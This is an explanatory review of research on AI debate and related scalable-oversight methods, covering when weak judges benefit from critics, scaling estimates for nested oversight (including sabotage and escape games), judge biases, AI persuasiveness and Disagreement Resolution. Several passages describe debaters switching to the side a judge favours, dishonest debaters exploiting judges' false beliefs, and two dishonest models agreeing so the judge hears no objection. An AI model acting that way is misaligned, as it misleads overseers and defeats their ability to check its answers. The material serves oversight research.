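The second condition is what the judge does with the criticism. Some judges tested the critic's claims themselves, for example by working through the program with a particular input. Others summarised what the critic and the proposer had said and weighed the two accounts against each other.

One programming task was to build a tree, a branching structure with a single root, in which the sizes of the points add up to a given total. A point's size is the number of points below it, plus one for the point itself. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, *n*, but the minimum possible total is 2*n* − 1. With three points, for instance, the total is at least 5, because the root has size 3 and each of the other two has size at least 1.

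Without a critic, the judge went through the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, made a table of ticks and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the program's minimum was too low. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried three points with a total of 3, saw that the program would wrongly report this as possible, and rejected the solution.

A gpt-oss judge failed in a much easier case. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The critic identified this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table that credited the program with a special rule for zero, which the program didn't have. It dismissed the criticism and accepted the solution with 99 percent confidence.

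Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts to estimate how common each behaviour was. The judges in the successful pairings had done their own checking in 91 to 100 percent of their correct verdicts in debates. The gpt-oss judge checked 82 percent of the time with only a consultant but 31 percent of the time in a debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67 to 53 percent. No person checked Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be due to chance in the sampling.

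Checking can also introduce errors. In another debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly described a working program, but the larger Qwen judge overruled them because of a nonexistent bug, which a line in the program specifically prevented.

### Five pairings are not many

In three pairings, the critic knew more and the judge checked. In the other two, neither condition held. Nobody has yet seen what happens when only one holds. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, and two of them were the only pairings tested on logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits their experiments.

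It also fits the 2024 results fairly well. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to check anything, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from copies of itself. But Elasky and colleagues warn that their conditions don't translate directly to debates with assigned positions. Recent work by Carro and colleagues also found that people gained from debate while weaker models mostly didn't. Jiang and colleagues found that the weakest judge did better when the two AIs resolved their disagreement together.

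If the hypothesis is right, the two conditions conflict as debaters become more capable. A wider gap between debaters and judge gives the critic more to offer but makes its objections harder for the judge to check. Debate would then work best at some intermediate gap, and nobody knows how large that gap is for human judges.

The group's earlier results were mostly negative. Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible, and debate made this worse. The later paper attributes some of this to faulty test questions. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, judges had accepted 90 percent of the answers marked wrong when they saw debates, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the answers. An automated review then found problems in 57 percent of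 the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. One task required a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last, but its test expected one day fewer. A judge who accepted a program that followed the instructions would be marked wrong.

Removing faulty questions is sensible, but the group got its positive results only after changing its tasks, so an independent replication would be valuable.

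Developers can also test the hypothesis for their own purposes before relying on debate. Elasky and colleagues suggest taking a small sample of problems with known answers, measuring whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge, and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the criticism. This is harder in areas where debate would be most useful, because few problems there have known answers.

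### One criticism instead of a debate

Elasky and colleagues also tested judges who saw the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement but not the two rounds of speeches. In the successful pairings, this worked as well as the full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate on 94 to 99 percent of the problems. For the larger Qwen pairing, leaving out the speeches cut the estimated cost per problem from about 6 cents to 2 cents.

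The speeches changed many verdicts only for the smallest Qwen judge. They led it to accept 104 solutions it would otherwise have rejected, and to reject 28 it would have accepted, but its macro-F1 didn't improve.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a procedure that uses fewer resources than debate, called "answer, critique, judge". It resembles earlier work in which model-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, although the models sometimes invented flaws. When the judge can check the criticism directly, the procedure avoids the endless criticism of criticisms that worried Irving and colleagues.

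Adding a second speaker does not by itself explain the gain. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants independently write and defend solutions. With two consultants, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one, and the smallest did significantly worse. The second consultant gave the judge more arguments but did not examine the first consultant's answer.

This fits poorly with the idea that debaters find the crux by arguing back and forth. In the tree problem, the critic reduced a whole program to one checkable claim without the proposer's help. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that three rounds of debate were no better than one, and the studies with hidden stories gave similar results. So far, experiments with AI debaters have shown that an opponent can help the judge, but not that a longer exchange helps more.

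The results are still a weak test of recursive debate. A program is a complete argument, so the critic can read all of it and point directly to a faulty line. In theory, debate needs several rounds only when an argument is too long to write out. Elasky and colleagues used two rounds in which both sides spoke at the same time, and no rule required the second round to be narrower than the first. A judge who could already check the critic's first objection did not need a narrower one.

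Replies should also protect the judge from bad criticism. On the programming problems, critics wrongly rejected the solution in 3 to 11 percent of cases. One critic skipped a step while working through the code and so claimed that a correct program failed. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the mistake. An attentive judge could have spotted the error from this exchange, but it shows how poorly current models use a second turn.

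Training might make later rounds more useful. Elasky and colleagues offer a pessimistic reading, in which rebuttals are useless and developers should train critics to write one good objection, and an optimistic one, in which debaters would learn to use later rounds if their reward depended on it. In their February experiments, choosing the best of four speeches helped debate more than consultancy on the logic puzzles, which is slight evidence for the optimistic reading.

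Rebuttals are also worth keeping in training because they might deter false criticism, even if they rarely change a verdict. An untrained critic usually raises an objection because it has found one, but a critic trained to win would be rewarded for any objection the judge believed. Without a rebuttal, only the judge could catch a false one. No experiment has tested this deterrent effect, and *debate with self play best of n optimization* notes that there is little work of any kind on debate as a training reward.

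### How success changes with the size of the gap

Developers want to know how much stronger the debaters can become before the judge stops being useful. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten times for every loss.

Thirteen language models served as judges and debaters, and each received a separate rating for each role. Their general ability was measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The main debate test used 20 questions about common misconceptions, with no hidden article.

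More capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters had no more success against a given judge, probably because their opponents became stronger too. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because a model specialised in judging might be able to cope with very persuasive debaters. They found a similar pattern on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, ability made little difference in either role.

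They then used the fitted ratings to estimate how well nested oversight would work, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a still stronger one, until the chain reaches the system that developers want to control. Every step has to succeed, so two independent steps that each work 80 percent of the time both succeed only 64 percent of the time.

For a gap of 400 points between the first judge and the final system, the estimated success rate was 51.7 percent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for three other games: finding a hidden traitor, detecting sabotaged code and stopping a simulated escape. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a judge who flips a coin will pick the right side of a debate half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. At this gap, the debate judge is therefore predicted to do less than two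 percentage points better than a coin flip. With wider gaps, the estimate falls further towards 50 percent.

The prediction is less certain than its decimal point suggests. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so the researchers never observed a gap as large as 400. The prediction also fits poorly with their finding about debaters. If greater ability didn't help debaters at all, a given judge would do equally well against stronger ones, and success would fall only if developers started with a weaker judge. Any other decline has to come from a slight upward slope in the debaters' fitted ratings, which the researchers can't measure precisely with 20 questions.

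A single number for the gap also leaves out how often the judge checks a criticism, which mattered in the 2026 experiments. Two judges with the same general rating might differ greatly in this. A better study would vary the judge and the critic separately on problems with known answers, as Elasky and colleagues began to do when they replaced the Qwen judge.

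## Judges with prior beliefs and debaters skilled at persuasion

A judge who reasons well can still get a debate wrong because he already believes the wrong answer. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. For example, many people accept the argument that flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. They accept it because roses are flowers, but the same reasoning would show that cows are flowers, since cows also need water.

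This bias can distort any human feedback, but debate is especially vulnerable to it. In the free functor example, the judge could settle a dispute in a subject he didn't understand because he only had to check whether one step followed from premises both debaters accepted. Belief bias makes people worse at this kind of check. A judge who disbelieves a premise or finds the conclusion absurd may reject a valid step on which the whole verdict depends. A dishonest debater who knows what the judge believes can also steer the debate towards the claim the judge is most likely to get wrong.

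Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies in 2018. Developers could use more than one judge, select people who judge well, give them better instructions and let them practise. Developers could also identify the questions people can't judge fairly and avoid them, but this is hard when nobody knows the right answers.

### What the judge should reward

Good instructions for a judge are surprisingly hard to write. Suppose the debaters must add up a long list of numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. An honest debater should split the list in half and state the subtotal of each half, as in the prime-counting game.

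The obvious instruction for the judge is to choose the answer that seems more likely to be true. Early in training, this instruction gives neither debater a reason to split the list. Both debaters still make many mistakes, so the judge shouldn't trust their subtotals, and he can't check them. Catching an opponent's error doesn't help much, because a debater who gets a subtotal wrong may still have the right total. The verdict therefore depends mostly on what the judge believed beforehand.

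The same instruction causes a different problem late in training. If one debater always answers first and has learned to answer correctly, the judge will notice that the first answer is nearly always right. He then has good reason to treat the second debater's objections as lies. Once he ignores them, the first debater can be careless or dishonest and still win.

The judge could instead set his own beliefs aside and score only the arguments, as some judges of school debates do. Any claim or refutation then stands unless the other side answers it. This reduces belief bias but rewards whoever speaks last. Another option is to rule against the first debater caught saying something false. In a dispute over a sum, the safest strategy is then to state the total and refuse to explain it, because each subtotal is another chance to be caught.

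Under a better rule, the judge's trust in a claim depends on how many turns are left. If a claim goes unchallenged with ten turns remaining, the judge assumes that the debater could have defended it for ten turns. With no turns remaining, he accepts only what he finds convincing himself. If a debater challenges a claim, the debate moves to that claim. A debater now benefits from splitting the list, because unchallenged subtotals count in the debater's favour.

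This rule still assumes that the opponent would have challenged a false claim, which isn't true at the start of training. It is also an open question how much a judge should conclude from a claim going unchallenged. At the last turn, the judge has to rely on his own beliefs again.

The judge's trust in the first answer is easier to deal with. Developers can hide which debater answered first or assign each debater one of two fixed answers. The experiments on biased judges all use fixed answers, so they don't test the effect of this trust.

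### Judges chosen for their beliefs

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 candidates and chose 34 judges who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources. Each session had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

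| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

According to the abstract, debate helped mainstream judges most, with an improvement of 15.2 percentage points. This is the difference between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and about half of it arose because consultancy made them less accurate. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. For sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was 4.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

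Consultancy did the most damage when a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge then gave up the right answer about 60 percent of the time. An opponent made it harder to talk these judges out of the right answer. Across all sessions with mainstream judges, 22.9 percent of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6 percent of debates.

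The study is a weaker test of belief bias than its design suggests, because the two groups started with almost the same accuracy. Sceptical views about the pandemic seem not to have pushed people much towards wrong answers on these claims. A strong believer in masks might even be inclined to reject the true claim about cloth masks.

Among judges who started with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5 percent of those with little confidence in it (40 or below on a 100-point scale) but only 33.3 percent of those with strong confidence (70 or above). Consultancy corrected 41.9 percent of the strongly confident judges, though the difference from debate could be due to chance. Overall, debate was much better than consultancy at protecting correct beliefs, but there is no sign that it was better at correcting firmly held wrong ones.

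### People who start with the wrong answer

In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules, very fast supercomputers and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The participant then chose between two specific statements, each consistent with one of the general ones. For the aircraft question, these were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and then gave up.

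Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and then the participant chose again. Each debater had to stay consistent with the matching general statement. In this example, the dishonest debater had to deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner, while its opponent described Concorde.

The rise in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent mentioned earlier comes from 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate. Nineteen of them, or 35 percent of those who started out wrong, changed to the right answer, while four, or 11 percent of those who started out right, changed to the wrong one. The debates therefore did more than make everyone doubt their first answer. In consultancy, the accuracy of 80 judges fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

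Even so, 57.6 percent is not much better than guessing. Someone who flipped a coin 92 times would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. Judges who started with the false general belief improved the most, from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, but that is still below chance. There were only 45 of them, and their improvement isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

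Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same subject. They were right 58.4 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 49 to 67 percent, so these judges may have been guessing.

### More than one judge

Majority voting makes a group more accurate than its members only if the members are right more often than not. If three judges decide independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35 percent of the time. Adding judges therefore helps with random mistakes but makes a shared bias worse.

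Carro and colleagues tested voting by later putting judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, the best human result in the study. But in groups where most members had started with the false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7 percent of the time after the debate.

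Letting the judges talk to each other didn't make them more accurate. In another part of the study, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their confidence rose by about five points. Among people who discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy rose by three points, which could easily be chance.

When a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus through discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. The loss came mainly from panels in which the researchers had instructed two of the three judges to hold the right general belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 percent. Without the consensus rule, a lone judge with the right general belief gave up the correct answer 25.8 percent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong one adopted it only 17.7 percent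 of the time. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

Panels that mixed judges from several models did better. With seven such judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The researchers also gave these judges different demographic descriptions, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the descriptions caused the improvement. Still, the result supports choosing judges who are unlikely to share a bias rather than simply adding more judges.

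### Models as stand-ins for human judges

Researchers often use a language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive, but a model's results are doubtful evidence about people. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models, including five commercial ones.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
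| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, but the change just misses the usual threshold for significance. All three small open models also got worse, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

These models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate, and it could still confuse them. The human judges started below 50 percent accuracy and had much more room to improve, so the comparison doesn't show that people are better judges than models. After the debates, all five commercial models were far more accurate than the people.

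To get models that started out wrong, the researchers instructed them to hold the false general belief, though this is a poor imitation of a belief that a person has held for years. They told each model to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if it heard good enough reasons. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. Some of this difference may come from which instruction each model followed more closely.

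Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o each human judge's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19 so that it would imitate that person more closely. After debates, these imitations were right up to 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges. The researchers suggest using such model judges to supervise AI. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

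A model can be more accurate than people and still be a poor substitute for them in an experiment. If the experiment tests whether people would be fooled, the model has to be fooled by the same things. The imitations gave the same verdict as the person they imitated in 66.1 percent of debates. Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 61 percent of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o with no personal details agreed with the people slightly more often, in 67.9 percent of debates.

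A developer who only wants good verdicts may still prefer the more accurate judge. But that judge also has weaknesses, and the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that these weaknesses vary by model. For predicting what people would decide, training a judge on many real human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did, is more promising than describing a person in a prompt.

### Judges who know what the AI thinks

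A judge may also have automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and overlook evidence against it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how automation bias combines with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

In one study, 106 hired freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

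GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. Participants with the list were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent, so after hours of research they did no better than if they had accepted GPT-4's answer. Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as confirmation. One reason for these results was the poor quality of the lists. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought that only 39 percent of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

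A smaller experiment came closer to debate. Its 192 participants could chat with GPT-3.5, which was right 75 percent of the time by itself. Participants who only chatted were right 69 percent of the time. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73 percent of the time, which isn't significantly different from the model alone. Neither experiment had the two sides reply to each other, so the results provide little evidence about whether a full debate would overcome the bias.

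Recchia and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation for the results of a 2022 experiment led by Bowman, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants did best when they asked the model least. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If a model is right 75 percent of the time and a person knows the answers to a random fifth of the questions, this strategy gets 80 percent right, even though the person catches no errors on questions they couldn't already answer. The gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

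Ideally, a judge should not know which answer the AI would give by itself. This is easy to arrange when debaters are assigned positions, but harder in open debate, where one side defends the AI's own answer. Hiding the answer may not be enough if the judge can guess it. For instance, someone judging a debate about whether an AI system is safe may assume that a generally reliable system is right about that too.

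### Whether debaters argue better for what they believe

A debater that experimenters label dishonest may believe the wrong answer it defends, and may then argue as well as an honest one. Carro, Mester and colleagues tried to measure the effect of belief directly in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeating and rewording each question. They kept the 145 on which every model gave a consistent answer, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

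All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing which model had written them, it rated the arguments that models had made against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's beliefs could explain both results. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, regardless of which models were arguing or in what order. Language models learn from similar data, so the judge probably shared many of the debaters' opinions. A debater defending its own belief would then often be defending the judge's too, and would win without arguing any better. The questions also have no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether the judge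 got closer to the truth.

A more worrying finding concerns debates with open positions, where the debater chooses its side. Before some of these debates, the researchers described the judge to the debater as someone likely to disagree with it. The models often abandoned their own view and chose the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely changed sides when told nothing about the judge. If training rewards winning, debaters have a strong reason to learn what their judges believe and argue for it.

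### When both sides are persuasive

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the experts chose the topic, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

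The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from presenting a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Debates usually limit the length of each turn, which should weaken this advantage, but a short limit can also prevent an honest debater from explaining a difficult point.

Debate gives the judge two equally persuasive systems, so their skill should cancel out. The COVID-19 study supports this for mainstream judges, since the same model misled far fewer of them when a copy of it argued the other side. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters improved the accuracy of a judge who could not see the story.

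If the two debaters' arguments cancelled out exactly, the judge would end up where he started. A judge biased towards the wrong answer will reach the right one only if the honest debater is more persuasive by a wide enough margin to overcome that bias. Suppose he starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. The honest debater's arguments multiply the odds of the right answer by four, and the dishonest debater's arguments halve them. Together they double those odds, so the judge still favours the wrong answer by 9 to 2.

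The effect of better debaters depends on how much skill strengthens each side's arguments. If greater skill squares both sides' factors, the honest arguments have a factor of 16 and the dishonest ones a factor of 4. The odds for the wrong answer then fall to 9 to 4, and still better debaters would eventually convince the judge of the truth. If greater skill multiplies both factors by the same amount, the odds stay at 9 to 2 however good the debaters become. Khan and colleagues' result fits the first case, but their judges had no strong prior beliefs about the stories. When everyone could see the material, Kenton and colleagues found no clear gain from stronger debaters.

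The studies of biased judges probably also understate the danger, because the researchers wrote the false statements or took them from existing collections. A debater in training could choose its own answers and learn over many debates which falsehoods people most readily believe. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe how judges do on average, not how they would do against the most damaging claims a debater could find.

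## Replacing advocacy with a joint search for the crux

A debater is rewarded for winning, so it can benefit from a judge's false beliefs. Jiang and colleagues propose replacing the contest with Disagreement Resolution, in which two AI systems that disagree try to work out why. Either may change its answer before a weaker judge reads the result. They adapted the method from double crux, a technique for arguments between people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches at its reasoning workshops.

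### Double crux

*Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in CFAR's handbook, suggests that people who disagree compare the beliefs behind their conclusions instead of arguing about the conclusions themselves, as people usually do. A belief is a crux for someone if finding out that it was false could change their mind about the conclusion. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that could change either person's mind.

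Suppose Alice thinks a school should require uniforms and Bob doesn't. Alice says uniforms reduce bullying, save parents money and look smart. Bob says they are expensive, children hate them and they do nothing about bullying. Each then asks what would change their own mind. Alice would still want uniforms if they cost more than ordinary clothes, so the price isn't a crux for her. She would change her mind if uniforms made no difference to bullying. Bob would accept the cost and the complaints if uniforms did reduce bullying. Their double crux is whether uniforms reduce bullying, and they can look at what happened in schools that introduced them.

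Sabien counts this as success even before anyone looks up the answer, because Alice and Bob now agree that the school should have uniforms if they reduce bullying and not otherwise. To get there, they may have to agree on what counts as bullying. They should also imagine learning the answer and ask whether it would change their minds. Sometimes a person finds that they were wrong about the claim and still holds the original view, in which case their real reason was something else.

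In a debate, Alice has no reason to tell Bob what would change her mind, because he would attack it and win. Sabien describes people hiding their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points so that the other side wastes time on the rest. Bob can win by refuting a single point, but he has to work out which one himself. And if the debaters have assigned positions, neither is allowed to concede, so the judge always has to choose between two opposing answers.

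Double crux depends on good faith, since someone who wanted to win could name a false crux. It also depends on the participants knowing enough about the subject. A reader of Sabien's chapter described people with no medical training discussing whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched for a crux among their existing beliefs, when they needed a textbook on surgery. Sabien acknowledges that the technique has not been formally studied, so the evidence for it is the experience of people who use it.

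Some disagreements are about definitions or values rather than facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning from podcast interviews about the risks of AI. Optimists and pessimists about human extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs. In arguments about AI companions, definitions and values mattered more. One guest cited measured reductions in loneliness. Another's reasoning didn't conflict with those measurements, but it implied that relief from an artificial partner might not be the kind of good that matters. Speakers also left about 40 percent of their definitions and value judgements unstated, compared with 9 percent of their factual claims, so the crux may be something that neither side has mentioned.

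### How two models resolve a disagreement

Disagreement Resolution works as follows.

1. Two strong models separately answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning.
2. If their answers differ, each model reads the other's answer and reasoning. It lists every concrete conflict and says which side has the better argument on each.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
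4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker model, the judge, reads their final answers and reasoning and chooses an answer. It may reject an answer that both models accept.

Jiang and colleagues define a crux as a disputed premise, inference or subquestion. Their procedure is looser than double crux because they ask the models for conflicts rather than for a claim that would change a model's position, and the models don't have to settle on a shared crux.

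In one question from the study, the solver has to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and then pick out an intermediate result. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the correct choice is 3/7. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7 and GPT-4o chose 6. After reading each other's reasoning, they swapped answers, and on the next turn they swapped back. On the third turn, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again and Claude kept it, pointing out that GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, left out one of the sevens. The judge accepted their answer.

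The missing seven was the crux, and it was easy to check. But the discussion nearly ended on the wrong answer, 6. Claude switched to 6 on the first turn, and the models would have agreed and stopped there if GPT-4o had not abandoned that answer on the same turn. When the same two models debated this question, Claude made the same objection about the missing seven, and the judge also chose 3/7.

### What the experiment found

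Jiang and colleagues tested the method with judges much weaker than the models they were judging. They drew difficult questions from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam (meant to challenge the best models). They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept the 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. None of these models is close to the strongest available now.

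In debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five rounds. Double consultancy also gave each model five rounds of argument.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

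Three sets of questions, two pairs of models and two judges made twelve conditions. Disagreement Resolution beat debate in ten of them, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Most of the advantage came from the pair of GLM and Kimi, where the average gain was 21.3 points, compared with 4.3 points for GPT-4o and Claude.

Comparing the two methods with the judge's unaided accuracy of 19.6 percent makes them look better than they should. A judge working alone had to choose among all the options, while a judge who heard from two models could concentrate on two answers, one of which was always right. Picking between those two at random would be right 50 percent of the time, and debate did no better on average. Accuracy varied widely between datasets. GPT-4o-mini was right after 64 to 69 percent of the debates about GPQA but only about a third of those about Humanity's Last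 Exam.

Disagreement Resolution beat the coin toss, but a developer could have done slightly better by skipping the discussion and always taking the stronger model's first answer, which would have been right 64.6 percent of the time. Claude was more accurate than GPT-4o on all three sets of questions, and Kimi was more accurate than GLM. A developer would need only a few questions with known answers to find out which model was stronger.

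Jiang and colleagues also ran a fairer test of whether the discussion adds anything. They dropped questions until each model in a pair was initially right about half the time, so always trusting the same model would give about 50 percent accuracy. Disagreement Resolution then beat debate in 11 of 12 conditions, with a simple average of about 59 percent to debate's 42 percent. The models therefore seem to recognise the better argument somewhat more often than chance, and the method's success doesn't come only from deferring to the stronger model.

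Disagreement Resolution compares less favourably with double consultancy, in which the two models never speak to each other. It did better in nine conditions, but GPT-4o and Claude did worse with it on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges were right about 57 percent of the time after reading the models' separate explanations, but only 38 percent after the models had discussed the question. In every case, one model had started with the right answer, but the other often persuaded it to give that answer up.

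Debate did worse than double consultancy in eight of the twelve conditions, so replies from an opponent seem to have harmed these judges more than they helped. Debate also failed in the other capability-gap experiments when the judge was too weak to check the criticism. Part of Disagreement Resolution's lead over debate comes from how poorly debate worked here.

### Agreement traps

An agreement trap is a discussion that ends with both models accepting the wrong answer. In these experiments, one model always starts with the right answer, so a trap means that the model with the wrong answer persuaded it to switch.

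The judge offers almost no protection against this. The models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases. When they did, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607, although its instructions allowed it to object. The accuracy of the whole procedure is therefore roughly

P(both models right) + P(models still disagree) × *q*,

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right answer when the models still disagree. If they disagree in 4 percent of cases, replacing a judge who guesses with a perfect one adds only two percentage points. For GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, about 60 percent of discussions ended in an agreement trap, and the judge approved nearly all of them.

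This is why Disagreement Resolution loses its advantage with stronger judges. For GPT-4o and Claude, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about three points with better ones. A judge who can follow the arguments benefits from a debate, but can't improve a result the two models have already agreed on.

GLM-4.6's confidence ratings gave the judge practically no warning of a trap. Jiang and colleagues converted the models' ratings of high, medium and low into probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then calculated Brier scores, the squared errors of those probabilities. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.0625 on its right answers and 0.5625 on its wrong ones. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have reported high confidence almost every time.

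A confident model gets a good score whenever it is right and a bad one whenever it is wrong, so discussions that ended in agreement on the truth would have better scores even if confidence carried no information. These scores therefore don't establish Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that better-calibrated models, whose confidence matches their accuracy, are more likely to agree on the truth.

Disagreement Resolution also provably beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models are well calibrated. The proof guarantees an accuracy of about 1 − 8β, where β is the average Brier score. This guarantee exceeds 50% only if β is below 0.0625, which no model can achieve on the three-level scale. The theorem therefore doesn't support the measured results, although a method can do better than its guarantee.

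Some models also changed their minds too easily. GPT-4o switched answers on 86 percent of its turns, from wrong to right on 50 percent and from right to wrong on 36 percent. Claude switched on 46 percent of its turns, almost equally often in each direction. If a model adopts whatever it has just read without weighing the crux, its agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### What happens if a model is dishonest

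These traps arose between models that were trying to cooperate. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say a fundamentally dishonest model would pose a similar problem for debate.

Debate gives an honest opponent a reason to keep objecting and puts the objection in front of the judge. In Disagreement Resolution, a dishonest model only has to persuade the other model. The judge then sees two models agreeing and hears no objection. Two dishonest models could also simply agree with each other. This risk would probably grow if developers used the judge's approval as a training reward, because the judge Jiang and colleagues used approved almost anything the models agreed on. They didn't train models with either method, so they have no evidence about the effect of training.

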